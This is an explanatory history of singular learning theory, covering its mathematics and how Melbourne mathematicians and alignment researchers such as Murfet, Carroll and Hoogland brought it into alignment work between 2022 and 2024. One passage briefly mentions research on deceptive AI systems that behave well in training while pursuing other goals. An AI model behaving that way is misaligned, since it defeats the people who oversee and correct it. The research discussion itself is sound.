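# How singular learning theory entered AI alignment research, 2022 to 2024

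## What is singular learning theory?

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a branch of mathematical statistics. It describes how Bayesian learning behaves as data accumulate in models, such as neural networks, where different parameter settings can produce exactly the same predictions. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory with his students and collaborators. His 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, set out its main results.

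Between 2022 and 2024, the theory gained a second audience in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, an introduction for that audience, Carroll (2023) says at the outset that Watanabe has rigorously proved the core theorems, but that their relevance to modern deep learning and to alignment is still speculative.

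### Regular and singular models

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each setting w of d adjustable numbers called parameters. In a neural network, these are the weights and biases. The data X₁, …, Xₙ come from an unknown true distribution. The sample loss Lₙ(w) is the average of −log p(Xᵢ|w), which is low when p(x|w) gives high probability to the observed data. The population loss L(w) is the average of −log p(x|w) over the true distribution instead of the n samples. SLT is mostly about the shape of L.

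A Bayesian learner starts from a prior φ(w), a probability for each parameter before any data. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior by the probability that each parameter gave to the data, which yields the posterior:

posterior weight of w ∝ φ(w) · e^(−n·Lₙ(w))

The learner keeps every parameter and reweights them all with each new sample. The weight of a region of parameter space is the sum (strictly, the integral) of the weights inside it, so a region can have a large weight either because its best parameter fits the data very well or because many of its parameters fit almost as well as its best one.

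Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if no two parameter settings give the same distribution and if its Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the distribution responds to small parameter changes, is always positive definite. In a regular model, every small change to the parameters changes the predictions. Any other model is singular. Ordinary linear regression is regular. Watanabe lists neural networks, normal mixtures, Bayesian networks and hidden Markov models as singular, and says that hidden layers or hidden variables generally make a model singular.

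A single neuron is enough to see why. Most modern networks use some relative of the ReLU, the function that returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU neuron with one input computes

a · max(0, bx + c)

Multiplying the incoming numbers b and c by any positive factor s and dividing the outgoing number a by s leaves the output the same for every x. Both conditions for regularity therefore fail, because each parameter setting with a nonzero output lies on a curve of settings that compute the same function, and a small step along the curve doesn't change the predictions.

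The amount of redundancy also varies across parameter space. When a = 0 in the formula above, the neuron outputs zero whatever b and c are, so two directions are free instead of one. If rescaling were the only redundancy, one could fix the scale of each neuron by convention and then use classical statistics. *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension* (Grigsby and Lindsey, 2024) says that the redundancy of ReLU networks is well known, but that its variation across parameter space is much less widely known. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who studies SLT and its use for AI, also emphasizes this variation in the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. He says the rescaling symmetry proves that a network is singular but is the dull part. He is more interested in how different kinds of solution have different kinds of degeneracy,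 meaning different ways to vary the parameters without changing the model.

### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory measures how degenerate a solution is with the learning coefficient, written λ. A lower λ means a more degenerate solution. Near the best parameter of a regular model, the population loss looks like a bowl, with one square per parameter added to its minimum value. In a singular model, some of the squares can be missing. Murfet gives an example with ten parameters. If the loss near a minimum is a sum of ten squares, the minimum is an isolated point and λ is 10/2 = 5. If only eight squares appear, the other two parameters can change without affecting the loss, so the minimum is a two-dimensional plane and λ is 8/2 = 4.

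The learning coefficient is defined by how quickly the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks as the tolerance for excess loss decreases. For a tolerance t, let V(t) be the prior probability of all parameters whose population loss is within t of the minimum. With k squares, the condition x₁² + … + x_k² < t describes a k-dimensional ball of radius √t, whose volume is proportional to t^(k/2). The exponent, k/2, is the learning coefficient. When the tolerance decreases by a factor of 100, the near-optimal volume shrinks by a factor of 10¹⁰ around the ten-square minimum but only 10⁸ around the eight-square one.

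Not every minimum is a sum of squares. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, gives the general law for small t:

V(t) ≈ c · t^λ · (−log t)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant, λ is a positive rational number and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number between 1 and d. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold, which many forum posts abbreviate to RLCT.

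In a simple example, a model has one parameter x, between −1 and 1, and its loss is x². The loss is below t when x lies between −√t and √t, an interval of length 2√t. This length is proportional to t^(1/2), so λ = 1/2, and it has no logarithmic factor, so m = 1.

Suppose there are two parameters, x and y, each between −1 and 1, and the loss is x²y². This loss arises, up to a constant, when a network multiplies its input by x and then by y, and the correct output is always zero. The loss is at its minimum along both axes, which form a cross. The area where x²y² < t is 4√t + 2√t·(−log t), and the second term dominates for small t. The exponent is still 1/2, but there is now one factor of −log t, so m = 2. At t = 0.0001, about 5.6% of the square has loss below t, compared with 1% if the loss were x².

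The cross also shows why counting curved directions does not work as a general measure. At the origin, where its two arms meet, the second derivatives of x²y² are all zero, so the count gives no effective parameters, even though most moves away from the origin raise the loss. The volume law gives the sensible answer of 1/2.

For harder cases, Watanabe uses Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities. It guarantees a change of variables after which the loss above its minimum is, locally, a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) and so on. The change of variables also scales volume by a factor that behaves like |u₁|^h₁ · |u₂|^h₂ and so on (the prior can contribute to the same factor). Then λ is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of variables that attain it. For example, Watanabe considers a small neural network with three parameters and loss (ab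 + c)² + a²b⁴. The method gives λ = 3/4 and m = 1, compared with λ = 3/2 for a regular model with three parameters.

Exact learning coefficients are hard to compute. Murfet described much of the theoretical work as one PhD student computing the coefficient of one model, and *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) still calls the literature on them sparse.

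The coefficient λ is at most d/2 as long as the prior is positive at the best parameters. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice in Bayesian statistics, is zero at singularities, and Watanabe notes that with it λ is at least d/2. The low coefficients of singular models therefore depend on using a prior that is not zero at the singularities.

A model can have several minima with different degrees of degeneracy, so researchers also measure λ near a chosen parameter. This local value is called the local learning coefficient (LLC), and it can be estimated for a trained network by sampling nearby parameters. The global coefficient is the smallest local coefficient among the best parameters, as restated in *Programs as Singularities* (2025). *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) restates the standard result that the local coefficient at an interior point does not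 change under any real analytic change of variables.

### The free energy formula

Free energy connects volume to learning. The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of the integral of φ(w)·e^(−n·Lₙ(w)) over that region. Regions with lower free energy have higher posterior weight, and the difference between two regions' free energies is the logarithm of the posterior odds between them.

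A rough argument gives its size. After n samples, a parameter whose loss exceeds the region's best by much more than 1/n has lost almost all its weight, because of the factor e^(−n·Lₙ(w)). The parameters that still count are those within about 1/n of the best, and their volume is V(1/n), or roughly c · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1). Each of them carries a factor of about e^(−nL), with L the loss at the best parameter. Multiply the two, take minus the logarithm, and the result is

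F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + constant-order terms

Watanabe proved this formula for the whole model, where L is the sample loss at the best parameter and the remainder stays bounded in probability as n grows. Applying the formula to separate regions gives each its own L, λ and m.

Statisticians had long used a special case of this formula, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978. It approximates the free energy of a regular model by nL + (d/2) log n, since λ = d/2 and m = 1 in a regular model. In a singular model, the BIC generally penalizes complexity too heavily. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) lists the BIC and the Akaike criterion among the tools that are not valid for such models.

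The second difference, which alignment researchers have emphasized more, is that a singular model's complexity penalty varies across regions of parameter space. Under the BIC, every parameter setting of a model has the same penalty, (d/2) log n, so the only way to reduce the free energy within that model is to fit the data better. In a singular model, the posterior can also trade accuracy against simplicity within a single network architecture, without a statistician choosing between architectures.

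The log log n term is usually minor, but it can matter. For the cross-shaped loss above, at n = 10,000, log log n is 2.2, about half of λ log n, which is 4.6.

### A Bayesian phase transition

Loss counts in proportion to n and the learning coefficient only in proportion to log n, so which of two regions is favored can change as data accumulate. Suppose region A has L = 0.10 and λ = 2, while region B has L = 0.09 and λ = 5, with m = 1 in both. B is more accurate but more complex. To leading order, the two are level when B's advantage in loss, 0.01n, equals its extra penalty, 3 log n, which happens at about n = 2,300.

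| Samples n | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Share of posterior weight in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 41.4 | 55.5 | under 0.0001% |
| 2,000 | 215.2 | 218.0 | 5.7% |
| 2,300 | 245.5 | 245.7 | 44% |
| 2,700 | 285.8 | 282.5 | 96% |
| 5,000 | 517.0 | 492.6 | practically 100% |

The shares assume that A and B are the only regions that matter. B is negligible for a long time, then most of the weight moves from A to B between 2,000 and 2,700 samples. A shift from one region of parameters to another as n grows is called a Bayesian phase transition. In a regular model, the posterior tightens around one point, so such a jump is unlikely once n is large.

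The crossing point of 2,300 is only a rough estimate. If the constant-order terms favoured A by 5, the crossing would move to about 2,900. Sampling noise also shifts it, because the measured difference in total loss between A and B fluctuates by an amount that grows like √n.

Carroll's *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* (2023) gives an example small enough to check by direct numerical integration. It has one parameter w between −2 and 2, a uniform prior, and a loss that exceeds its minimum by (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴, so both w = −1 and w = 1 are optimal. Near −1 the loss is quadratic and λ = 1/2. Near 1 it rises with the fourth power, so it is flatter and λ = 1/4. The region around 1 holds more posterior weight throughout. Carroll then raised the loss at w = 1 by 0.1, making the flatter solution slightly worse than the other. The region around it still held more weight at first, but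 only until about n = 17.

The example illustrates the trade-off well, but the leading terms of the formula do not predict it. They compare 0.1n with ¼ log n, and 0.1n is larger at every n, so the flat solution should never have led. It led because of the constant-order terms, which reflect the widths of the two wells. Including those widths, using the original shapes, gives a predicted crossing near n = 18. Carroll concedes in a footnote that the formulas are inadequate at low n. When n and the gap in λ are large, the leading terms mostly determine the outcome, but in a toy problem with a handful of samples they may not even get the order of events right.

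### Generalization error

The same coefficient governs how well a Bayesian learner predicts new data. Such a learner predicts by averaging over all parameters, each weighted by its posterior probability. The Bayes generalization loss G is the expected loss of that averaged prediction on a fresh sample. Watanabe's review gives an exact identity: the expected value of G after n samples equals the expected free energy at n + 1 minus the expected free energy at n. One more sample adds L to the term nL, and it adds log((n+1)/n), which is about 1/n, to log n. Hence

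expected G ≈ L + λ/n

The error above the optimum falls like λ/n, where n is the number of samples. With λ = 5 and 1,000 samples, this excess is 0.005. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2, so its excess grows with the number of parameters. A singular model can have many parameters and still have a small excess if its λ is small.

The posterior does not always concentrate in the region that predicts best. Applying the law separately to regions A and B gives an expected loss of 0.10 + 2/n for a learner confined to A and 0.09 + 5/n for one confined to B, so B predicts better once n exceeds 300. Yet the posterior stays mostly in A until n is about 2,300. By the identity above, the expected free energy is the running total of the expected prediction losses up to n, and B's larger early losses keep its total above A's until then. Watanabe notes more generally that the model and prior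 with the lowest free energy need not have the lowest generalization loss.

### What the theorems assume

These results hold as n tends to infinity, under conditions that Watanabe states. The set of parameters must be bounded and closed. The log-ratio between the best distribution in the model and the one at w must depend analytically on w, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around every point. ReLU networks do not automatically meet that condition, because a ReLU has a corner at zero.

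The free energy formula also requires the variability of the log-ratio to shrink along with its average near the optimum. This condition holds if some parameter reproduces the true distribution exactly, or if the true distribution is regular for the model. Watanabe warns that the condition fails in general when neither is the case. A language model trained on human text very probably meets neither requirement, because nobody supposes that any setting of its weights matches the true distribution of text. The formula is therefore a theorem for an idealized network, and applying it to a real one takes an extra assumption.

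The largest gap is that the theorems concern Bayesian learning with many samples, while engineers train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts one set of parameter values step by step to reduce error. A Bayesian phase transition occurs as the number of samples changes, whereas stages in SGD training occur as the number of training steps grows. Likewise, the λ/n law describes an average over the whole posterior, not the test error of one trained network. Whether SGD resembles Bayesian learning closely enough for the results to carry over is a separate question. Murfet told AXRP that going from Bayesian phase transitions to stages in SGD training is not, so far, theoretically justified. He treats the connection as a prediction to be checked by experiment.

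## How did alignment researchers come across the theory?

Singular learning theory reached AI alignment through a few mathematicians at the University of Melbourne, who had taken it up for reasons unrelated to AI safety. A paper, a thesis and a set of slides establish some of the dates between 2020 and 2022. The main evidence for motives and private exchanges is the participants' later accounts, especially Murfet's 2024 interview with AXRP.

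### Murfet and Watanabe's book

Murfet is an algebraic geometer, someone who studies the shapes defined by polynomial equations. By his own account, he spent decades on that subject and its links to string theory, then some years on linear logic. Friends and colleagues at UCLA, where he was a postdoc, got him to follow deep learning from about 2012, but only as a spectator.

Murfet began to take deep learning seriously after AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and a 2017 paper by Joel Hestness and colleagues. They had found that the error of neural networks falls as a power of the amount of training data. This suggested to Murfet that the field might have deep scientific content as well as clever engineering, and he looked for a way into it using the mathematics he already knew.

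In his book, Watanabe claimed that geometry was useful for statistics. Murfet recalls thinking this couldn't possibly be true, and he put the book away but came back to it some time later.

Few people could have helped Murfet with the theory. He remembers the field as Watanabe, his students and some collaborators, mostly in Japan. The exception he names is Shaowei Lin, who wrote his doctorate on the theory in the United States with the mathematician Bernd Sturmfels. Murfet also mentions Piotr Zwiernik, who worked out learning coefficients for graphical models with collaborators. One of Watanabe's tools, a version of the BIC that is valid for singular models, had by then spread among working statisticians, but the theory was very little known among people who study deep learning.

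*All you need is relative information* (Lin, 2021) discusses work relevant to the analyticity condition in Watanabe's theorems. Lin said that in singular models, relative information, which measures how far a model's distribution is from the true one, often isn't analytic. With Mathias Drton and Carlos Améndola, he had shown that one can derive the large-sample behaviour from a different function that is analytic and, in a suitable sense, equivalent. In many cases this function can be a polynomial. Lin later became director of research at the Topos Institute, a mathematics institute in California (SCAI, *Shaowei Lin*, 2023).

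### An invitation to deep learning theorists

The Melbourne group's first major statement, *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, is dated 23 October 2020. In it, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) observed that researchers had known for almost twenty years that neural networks are singular, yet the theory had had little influence on deep learning. They called their paper an invitation and gave three reasons to accept it.

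The first concerned flatness. Many researchers suspected that networks generalize well when training ends in a flat region of the loss, and they often measured flatness by curvature. Murfet and colleagues argued that the number of directions in which the loss rises matters more than how steeply it rises. If the k squares in the excess loss have coefficients c₁, …, c_k, the near-optimal volume at tolerance t is proportional to

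t^(k/2) / √(c₁ · … · c_k)

The curvatures c affect only the constant. Dividing one curvature by 10,000 multiplies the volume by 100 at every tolerance t. Removing that square multiplies the volume by a factor proportional to 1/√t, which exceeds any fixed factor once t is small enough.

Their second reason was that averaging over the posterior should give a lower error than using one trained parameter setting. The leading error term is λ/n for the average and C/n for the single setting. C equals λ in a regular model but is generally larger in a singular one. To test this, the group trained tiny networks with three inputs and three outputs, froze the early layers, and sampled the posterior over only the last layer or the last two. They then plotted the error against 1/n and measured the slope, with a lower slope being better.

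| Network design | One trained setting | Sampling the last layer | Sampling the last two layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 frozen hidden layer, linear final layers | 10.7 | 6.4 | 9.7 |
| 5 frozen hidden layers, linear final layers | 1.44 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| 1 frozen hidden layer, ReLU in final layers | 5.3 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 5 frozen hidden layers, ReLU in final layers | 1.98 | 1.47 | 0.84 |

Sampling performed best in all four designs. In the first design, sampling two layers was clearly worse than sampling one, although it should have been better, and the authors suspected that the sampler had trouble with the singular case. They also tried the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a bell curve around the trained weights. It gave slopes above 1,000 even when they applied it only to the last layer, where they had expected it to be sound. The experiment favours averaging,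 but it averaged over at most 18 weights, and the authors acknowledged that nobody can compute the full average for a realistic network.

The third reason was that simpler true distributions should have lower learning coefficients (λ), whereas in a regular model λ doesn't depend on the true distribution. The group took a network with five hidden neurons and 21 parameters and gave it three target functions of increasing complexity, built from three, four and five neurons. The estimates of λ rose from 0.526 to 0.540 to 0.555, as predicted. But the first two have standard deviations of about 0.027 and 0.025, so the total rise is about as large as the noise in one estimate.

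These numbers are also oddly small. For the five-neuron target, the perfect parameters form a smooth surface with 16 directions leading off it, so an ordinary quadratic rise in loss would give λ = 8. Murfet and colleagues concluded that the loss is not quadratic there. But if the loss rose at the same rate in all 16 directions, it would have to grow as roughly the 29th power of distance to give λ = 0.555. A fault in the sampling seems at least as likely. Reliable estimates of λ came only with later methods, and the early numbers are better read as showing what one might measure.

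The paper ended with open problems: whether SGD behaves like sampling from the posterior, how to estimate λ for large networks, and what happens when no parameter setting matches the true distribution. On the last problem, the paper suggested that the power laws of Hestness and others might be a sign of new phenomena in the theory, which is close to the question that had drawn Murfet in. None of these problems was about alignment. *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* put the paper online on 30 June 2022 with Susan Wei as first author, and later writers often cite this version as Wei, Murfet and colleagues (2023).

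### A thesis and a seminar in Roblox

In October 2021 Liam Carroll, one of Murfet's students, completed a master's thesis called *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*. Carroll reports in *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, a page about his research, that he demonstrated first-order and second-order phase transitions in the posteriors of simple ReLU networks. In physics, a system jumps between distinct states in a first-order transition, such as ice melting, and its state changes continuously in a second-order transition, such as heated iron losing its magnetism.

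Carroll produced his phase transitions by changing the true distribution, whereas the example of regions A and B above kept the true distribution fixed and increased the number of samples. His thesis gave worked examples of phase transitions in real but very small networks. It did not show that a network goes through such transitions as it learns from more data, let alone under SGD.

Carroll did not move straight from his thesis to alignment. According to his biography, he led six-day hikes in Tasmania in 2022 and 2023. He describes his interest in AI safety as newfound, and in 2023 he turned the thesis into a series of posts for alignment readers.

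The group also taught the theory publicly through metauni, a set of online seminars held in Discord and the game platform Roblox. metauni describes Murfet's seminar as a learning seminar on Watanabe's theory. Recordings in the series *singular learning theory* start from "what is learning?" and reach the main theorems in sessions 12 and 13. Session 20 covered the state of scaling laws in late 2022, and the next covered in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a task from examples in their input. By the end of that year, the seminar had moved from Watanabe's proofs to the behaviour of current AI systems.

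The seminar's attendees are harder to identify, because no attendance list seems to be public. Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, a former master's student of Murfet's, presented his thesis at session 24. The seminar reached alignment readers indirectly through LessWrong, a forum where much alignment discussion takes place. The forum's topic page *Singular Learning Theory* takes its list of references from the seminar.

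### The slides of May 2021

The earliest dated link between the Melbourne work and alignment researchers is a talk by Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who later helped develop the developmental interpretability agenda. His slides, *Singular Information Geometry* (Gietelink Oldenziel, 2021), are dated 12 May 2021.

The occasion was a summit called Finding the Right Abstractions, which aimed to bring together AI safety and applied category theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with how systems are composed of parts. Hirsh, who wrote the report on the summit, says it grew out of exchanges between the Topos Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does mathematical research on the safety of smarter-than-human AI. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's future, gave $50,000 for it, according to Spivak's *Cultivating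 Strategies* (2021). The program in Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* lists Gietelink Oldenziel's talk next to one by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who later wrote about how the theory might be relevant to alignment problems.

Part of the audience was thus interested in alignment, but the slides do not mention it. They start from classical statistics, show that a network as small as a·tanh(bx) is singular, and state Watanabe's λ/n law. Gietelink Oldenziel then suggested that overparameterized models work well because existing training methods somehow approximate the Bayesian average. This was a guess about an open problem, how SGD relates to the posterior, and the slides offer no argument for it. He closed by asking whether methods from category theory could help compute λ for large networks.

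The slides cite two references, one on thermodynamics and the other the Melbourne paper of 2020. Gietelink Oldenziel had evidently read that paper within seven months of its release, and may well have found Murfet through it.

### Why Murfet first answered no

Gietelink Oldenziel wrote to Murfet to ask how the theory could apply to alignment. Murfet told AXRP that he ignored the first email because he doesn't get to all of them, and that Gietelink Oldenziel persisted. He gave no date for the exchange. He remembers his original answer as "no, I don't think it is useful for alignment".

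He had two reasons. First, the alignment writing that made sense to him as a mathematician was by Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, and their work, though highly mathematical, seemed far from statistical learning theory. Second, singular learning theory was far from practice, and it was still unsettled whether Bayesian learning resembles training by SGD.

Murfet changed his mind more because of AI than because of the theory. He had read Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote in the mid-twentieth century about machines that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Murfet thought the problem was serious but not pressing, because AI did not work. He later came to believe that AI was going to work, but he did not connect the two beliefs until Gietelink Oldenziel's question forced him to.

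Murfet's reasons for doing mathematics also moved him in this direction. He saw his research as adding a brick to a wall that people had been building for a very long time, perhaps decades before somebody else would have. If machines would soon do the same work in 20 seconds for five cents of electricity, getting there early was worth much less, and he found it hard to carry on as before. Applying geometry to learning machines looked like a better use of his training. He also credits many personal conversations, especially with Farrugia-Roberts, who cared more about alignment than anyone else around him and discussed it with him the most.

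His second objection still stood when he said yes, because the relation between the posterior and SGD was as uncertain as when he had said no. Murfet agrees that the proposal he outlined in mid-2023, to study how structure forms in networks by analogy with developmental biology, was quite speculative at the time, but he thinks experiments have since made it much less so. In early 2025 he left the university to direct research at Timaeus, according to MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*.

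### Hoogland and the winter of 2022

Jesse Hoogland came from the alignment side. He joined the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program (MATS), run by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which paired newcomers with research mentors to help them enter the field. The announcement for the winter cohort, *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort*, gives an application deadline of 24 October 2022 and lists Wentworth and Kosoy among the mentors. According to MATS's *Jesse Hoogland*, the cohort had 58 scholars and 17 mentors.

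Hoogland worked in the stream on deceptive AI led by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher known for his work on systems that might behave well in training while pursuing other goals. MATS reports that Hoogland became interested in this period in how AI systems develop during training. The two topics are connected because a deceptive system would look fine from the outside, but tracking how its internal structure formed might reveal the deception. There is no record of whether Hoogland reasoned this way at the time.

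Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, remembers Jesse Hoogland telling him at an Effective Altruism Global conference, before the theory was fashionable, that he was interested in "this weird math theory". Filan wished him well with it. Early in 2023 Hoogland published an explanation of the theory on LessWrong. He then helped to organize a summit, which the Topos Institute (2023) announced for 19 June to 1 July, and Filan took a week off to listen to the lectures. In a later interview with Filan, *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland said that Murfet was the one who put forward the agenda of applying the theory to alignment, but he did not describe how he himself first came across the theory.

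## What did the explanatory posts on the alignment forums teach?

Alignment readers got two introductions to the theory in 2023. Hoogland published a long post on LessWrong in January. In June, Carroll published a sequence of five posts there and on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for alignment research.

Both authors addressed why large neural networks generalize, meaning that they do well on new data as well as on their training data. These networks have enough parameters to fit the training data in many different ways, and classical statistics predicts that such models will do badly on new data.

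### Flat basins

The usual explanation on LessWrong for why neural networks generalize, as Hoogland described it in *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, was that gradient descent settles in flat basins of the loss. The loss can be pictured as a landscape, with one point for each parameter setting. The steps of SGD keep carrying the parameters up the walls of a narrow pit, but die down near the floor of a wide basin. New data shift the landscape slightly, which raises the loss a lot in the pit but very little in the basin. A network that ends up in a wide basin should therefore do almost as well on new data as on old.

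Researchers often measure a basin's width by fitting a paraboloid to it using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The Hessian's eigenvalues are the curvatures in different directions, and the estimated volume is proportional to one over the square root of their product. Hoogland objected that trained networks have directions with no curvature, and a single zero eigenvalue makes the estimated volume infinite. A common fix is to add a small number ε to every eigenvalue, but then the answer depends on ε. With curvatures of 4 and 0, for example, ε = 0.01 gives a volume of about 5 in arbitrary units, and ε = 0.0001 gives about 50.

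Dinh and colleagues had already raised a different objection to curvature, according to *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (2024). Rescaling the weights of a ReLU neuron can make the Hessian's eigenvalues arbitrarily large without changing the neuron's function. In a · max(0, bx), multiplying b by 100 and dividing a by 100 changes no output, but it increases the curvature of the squared error in the a direction 10,000-fold. The same function can therefore have a sharp minimum or a flat one. This objection doesn't apply to the local learning coefficient, because rescaling doesn't change it.

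### From basins to valleys

Hoogland replaced the basin with a valley that has a river of constant, minimal loss along its floor. Moving along the river changes the weights but not the function, so the more dimensions the river has, the fewer parameters are left that can change the function. Rivers can also cross, like the two arms of the cross-shaped loss described earlier. The crossing is a singularity, a point where the set of best parameters has no well-defined tangent. Hoogland's central claim was that these singularities determine how a model learns and generalizes.

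Hoogland summarized the argument as a chain in which more complex singularities mean fewer effective parameters, which mean simpler functions, which mean better generalization. The first link restates what the learning coefficient λ measures. Watanabe's λ/n law also implies directly that, given many samples, a Bayesian learner with few effective parameters has low error on new data. But Hoogland offered no theorem connecting few effective parameters to simple functions, and critics later focused on that gap.

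The rivers come from symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the function the same. Hoogland listed several that every network of a given design has:

- Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their outgoing connections, changes nothing.
- Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes nothing, as above.
- In a transformer, the design behind current language models, one can multiply the numbers passed from layer to layer by any invertible matrix, as long as each layer undoes the multiplication before using them.

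He called these symmetries generic and not all that interesting. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings, but these are generally separate points, not a continuous set of minima, and extra copies of a minimum leave its λ unchanged.

The symmetries that mattered to Hoogland exist only at particular weights. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value. Several nonzero weights can also cancel each other out. A network can gain or lose such symmetries during training, which changes its number of effective parameters. Hoogland called this a kind of internal model selection.

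Much of the post explains the theory through physics. Apart from the prior, the posterior probability of weights w is proportional to e^(−n·Lₙ(w)), the same form as the probability of a physical state with energy Lₙ(w) at temperature 1/n. Many settings of the weights produce the same function, just as many arrangements of molecules produce the same pressure. The number of arrangements matters most in a hot system, and the energy matters most in a cold one. Collecting more data is like cooling the system, which shifts posterior probability from large regions to accurate ones.

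### The obstacles Hoogland listed

Hoogland raised ten objections to his own account and thought seven of them weak. One was that engineers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, but he expected most results to hold at any level of loss. Another was that the theorems concern infinite data. He answered that a few trillion tokens, the word pieces language models train on, are much closer to infinity than to zero.

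The free energy formula multiplies the learning coefficient λ by log n, where n is the number of samples. The natural logarithm of a trillion is only about 28, so the terms that the formula leaves out can still matter even with that many samples. A very broad basin can also behave like a valley when data is finite, because n samples cannot distinguish a direction with curvature far below 1/n from an exactly flat one.

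Hoogland conceded part of this when he discussed the last of his weak objections, that the theory was just a fancy way of talking about broad basins. He apologized for "introduction-clickbaiting" and said he expected small eigenvalues to be a useful guide to how well a specific network generalizes, though less useful than zeros. The theory seemed to him to explain instead why models should generalize on average.

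He took three objections seriously:

- The Bayesian generalization error is not what engineers usually mean by the term.
- In real applications, no setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly.
- The link between Bayesian inference and SGD is unclear. This was his biggest doubt, and he was not sold on the idea that neural networks do Bayesian inference.

The posts contained very little about alignment. In Hoogland's post, the word appears only in the name of the program that supported him. One of the directions that most excited him was predicting scaling laws, the regular way a network's loss falls as its size and data grow.

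### Effective dimension and Occam's razor

Carroll (2023), in *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, covered the same material more slowly and with more worked examples. He writes on his own page that he wanted to put his thesis into a "more palatable format" and timed the posts to the June workshop. He assumed readers knew basic Bayesian statistics and multivariable calculus but not algebraic geometry, and he recommended Hoogland's post as preparation.

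Part 0, *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, says that the theory's "potential application to alignment, is still speculative". Carroll had planned a post on alignment but dropped it when the developmental interpretability agenda appeared separately, so the sequence became a course in the theory. Its link to safety was a suggestion that phase transitions might help interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a network, understand how circuits form.

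Part 1 introduced λ as a measure of effective dimension, which Carroll defined as 2λ. Effective dimension can be a fraction. The losses w² and w⁴ each have one parameter and a single best value, but w² has an effective dimension of 1, while w⁴, with λ = 1/4, has an effective dimension of 1/2.

Part 2, *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, turned to the free energy formula. Carroll began with ordinary curve fitting, where the BIC works. He generated 61 noisy points from a quadratic and fitted four polynomials to them.

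| Polynomial | Parameters | Loss | BIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 2 | 0.9668 | 63.09 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 0.9283 | 62.80 |
| Cubic | 4 | 0.9280 | 64.83 |
| Degree 15 | 16 | 0.9243 | 87.22 |

The quadratic has the lowest BIC, so the method selects it, although the degree-15 curve fits the data best. (The last BIC appears to count 15 parameters. With 16 it would be 89.3.) The quadratic's BIC is only 0.29 lower than the straight line's, which corresponds to odds of about 1.3 to 1, so the data barely favor it. The example still shows clearly how the penalty keeps the more complicated curves from being selected.

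A statistician has to fit several models to make this comparison. In Carroll's Occam's razor, the posterior makes a similar comparison between regions of a single singular model.

### Why a ReLU network is singular

In part 3, Carroll worked out all the symmetries of a small network with two inputs, one hidden layer of ReLU nodes and one output. Two of the four kinds, rescaling and reordering the nodes, are always present. The other two depend on the function the network has to learn. One of them, node degeneracy, arises when the function needs fewer nodes than the network has.

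The other is orientation reversal, in which every node switches to the opposite side of its boundary. It relies on the identity

max(0, z) = max(0, −z) + z

Reversing a node therefore leaves behind a linear term z = w·x + b, where w is the node's weight vector and b its bias. If the weight vectors of all the nodes sum to zero, the terms that depend on x cancel, and the output bias can absorb the remaining constant. The original and reversed arrangements then compute the same function. If the original nodes are all off in a central region, the reversed nodes are all on there and cancel exactly.

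Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, mathematicians outside alignment research, were studying similar questions in the same month. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023) proved that if no layer is narrower than the input, some parameter settings have only the rescaling and reordering symmetries, while other networks have more. This supports Carroll's and Hoogland's distinction between symmetries that every network has and those that depend on the weights.

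### One node or two

Part 4 contains the main experiment of the sequence, taken from Carroll's thesis. The network has two hidden nodes, and it learns from data that a similar network generates:

f(x) = max(0, x₁cos θ + x₂sin θ − 1/3) + max(0, −x₁cos θ + x₂sin θ − 1/3)

The angle θ controls the directions of the two weight vectors, each of length 1. At θ = 0 they point in opposite directions, and as θ grows they turn toward each other. At 90 degrees they coincide, and the function becomes 2 · max(0, x₂ − 1/3). A single node with a weight vector of length 2 can compute this function, so the other node is redundant.

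Carroll compared two regions of parameter space. With the scale of each node fixed, both weight vectors in the two-node region have length close to 1. In the one-node region, one has length close to 2 and the other close to 0. For each angle, he drew 20,000 posterior samples in each of four runs and looked at where they fell.

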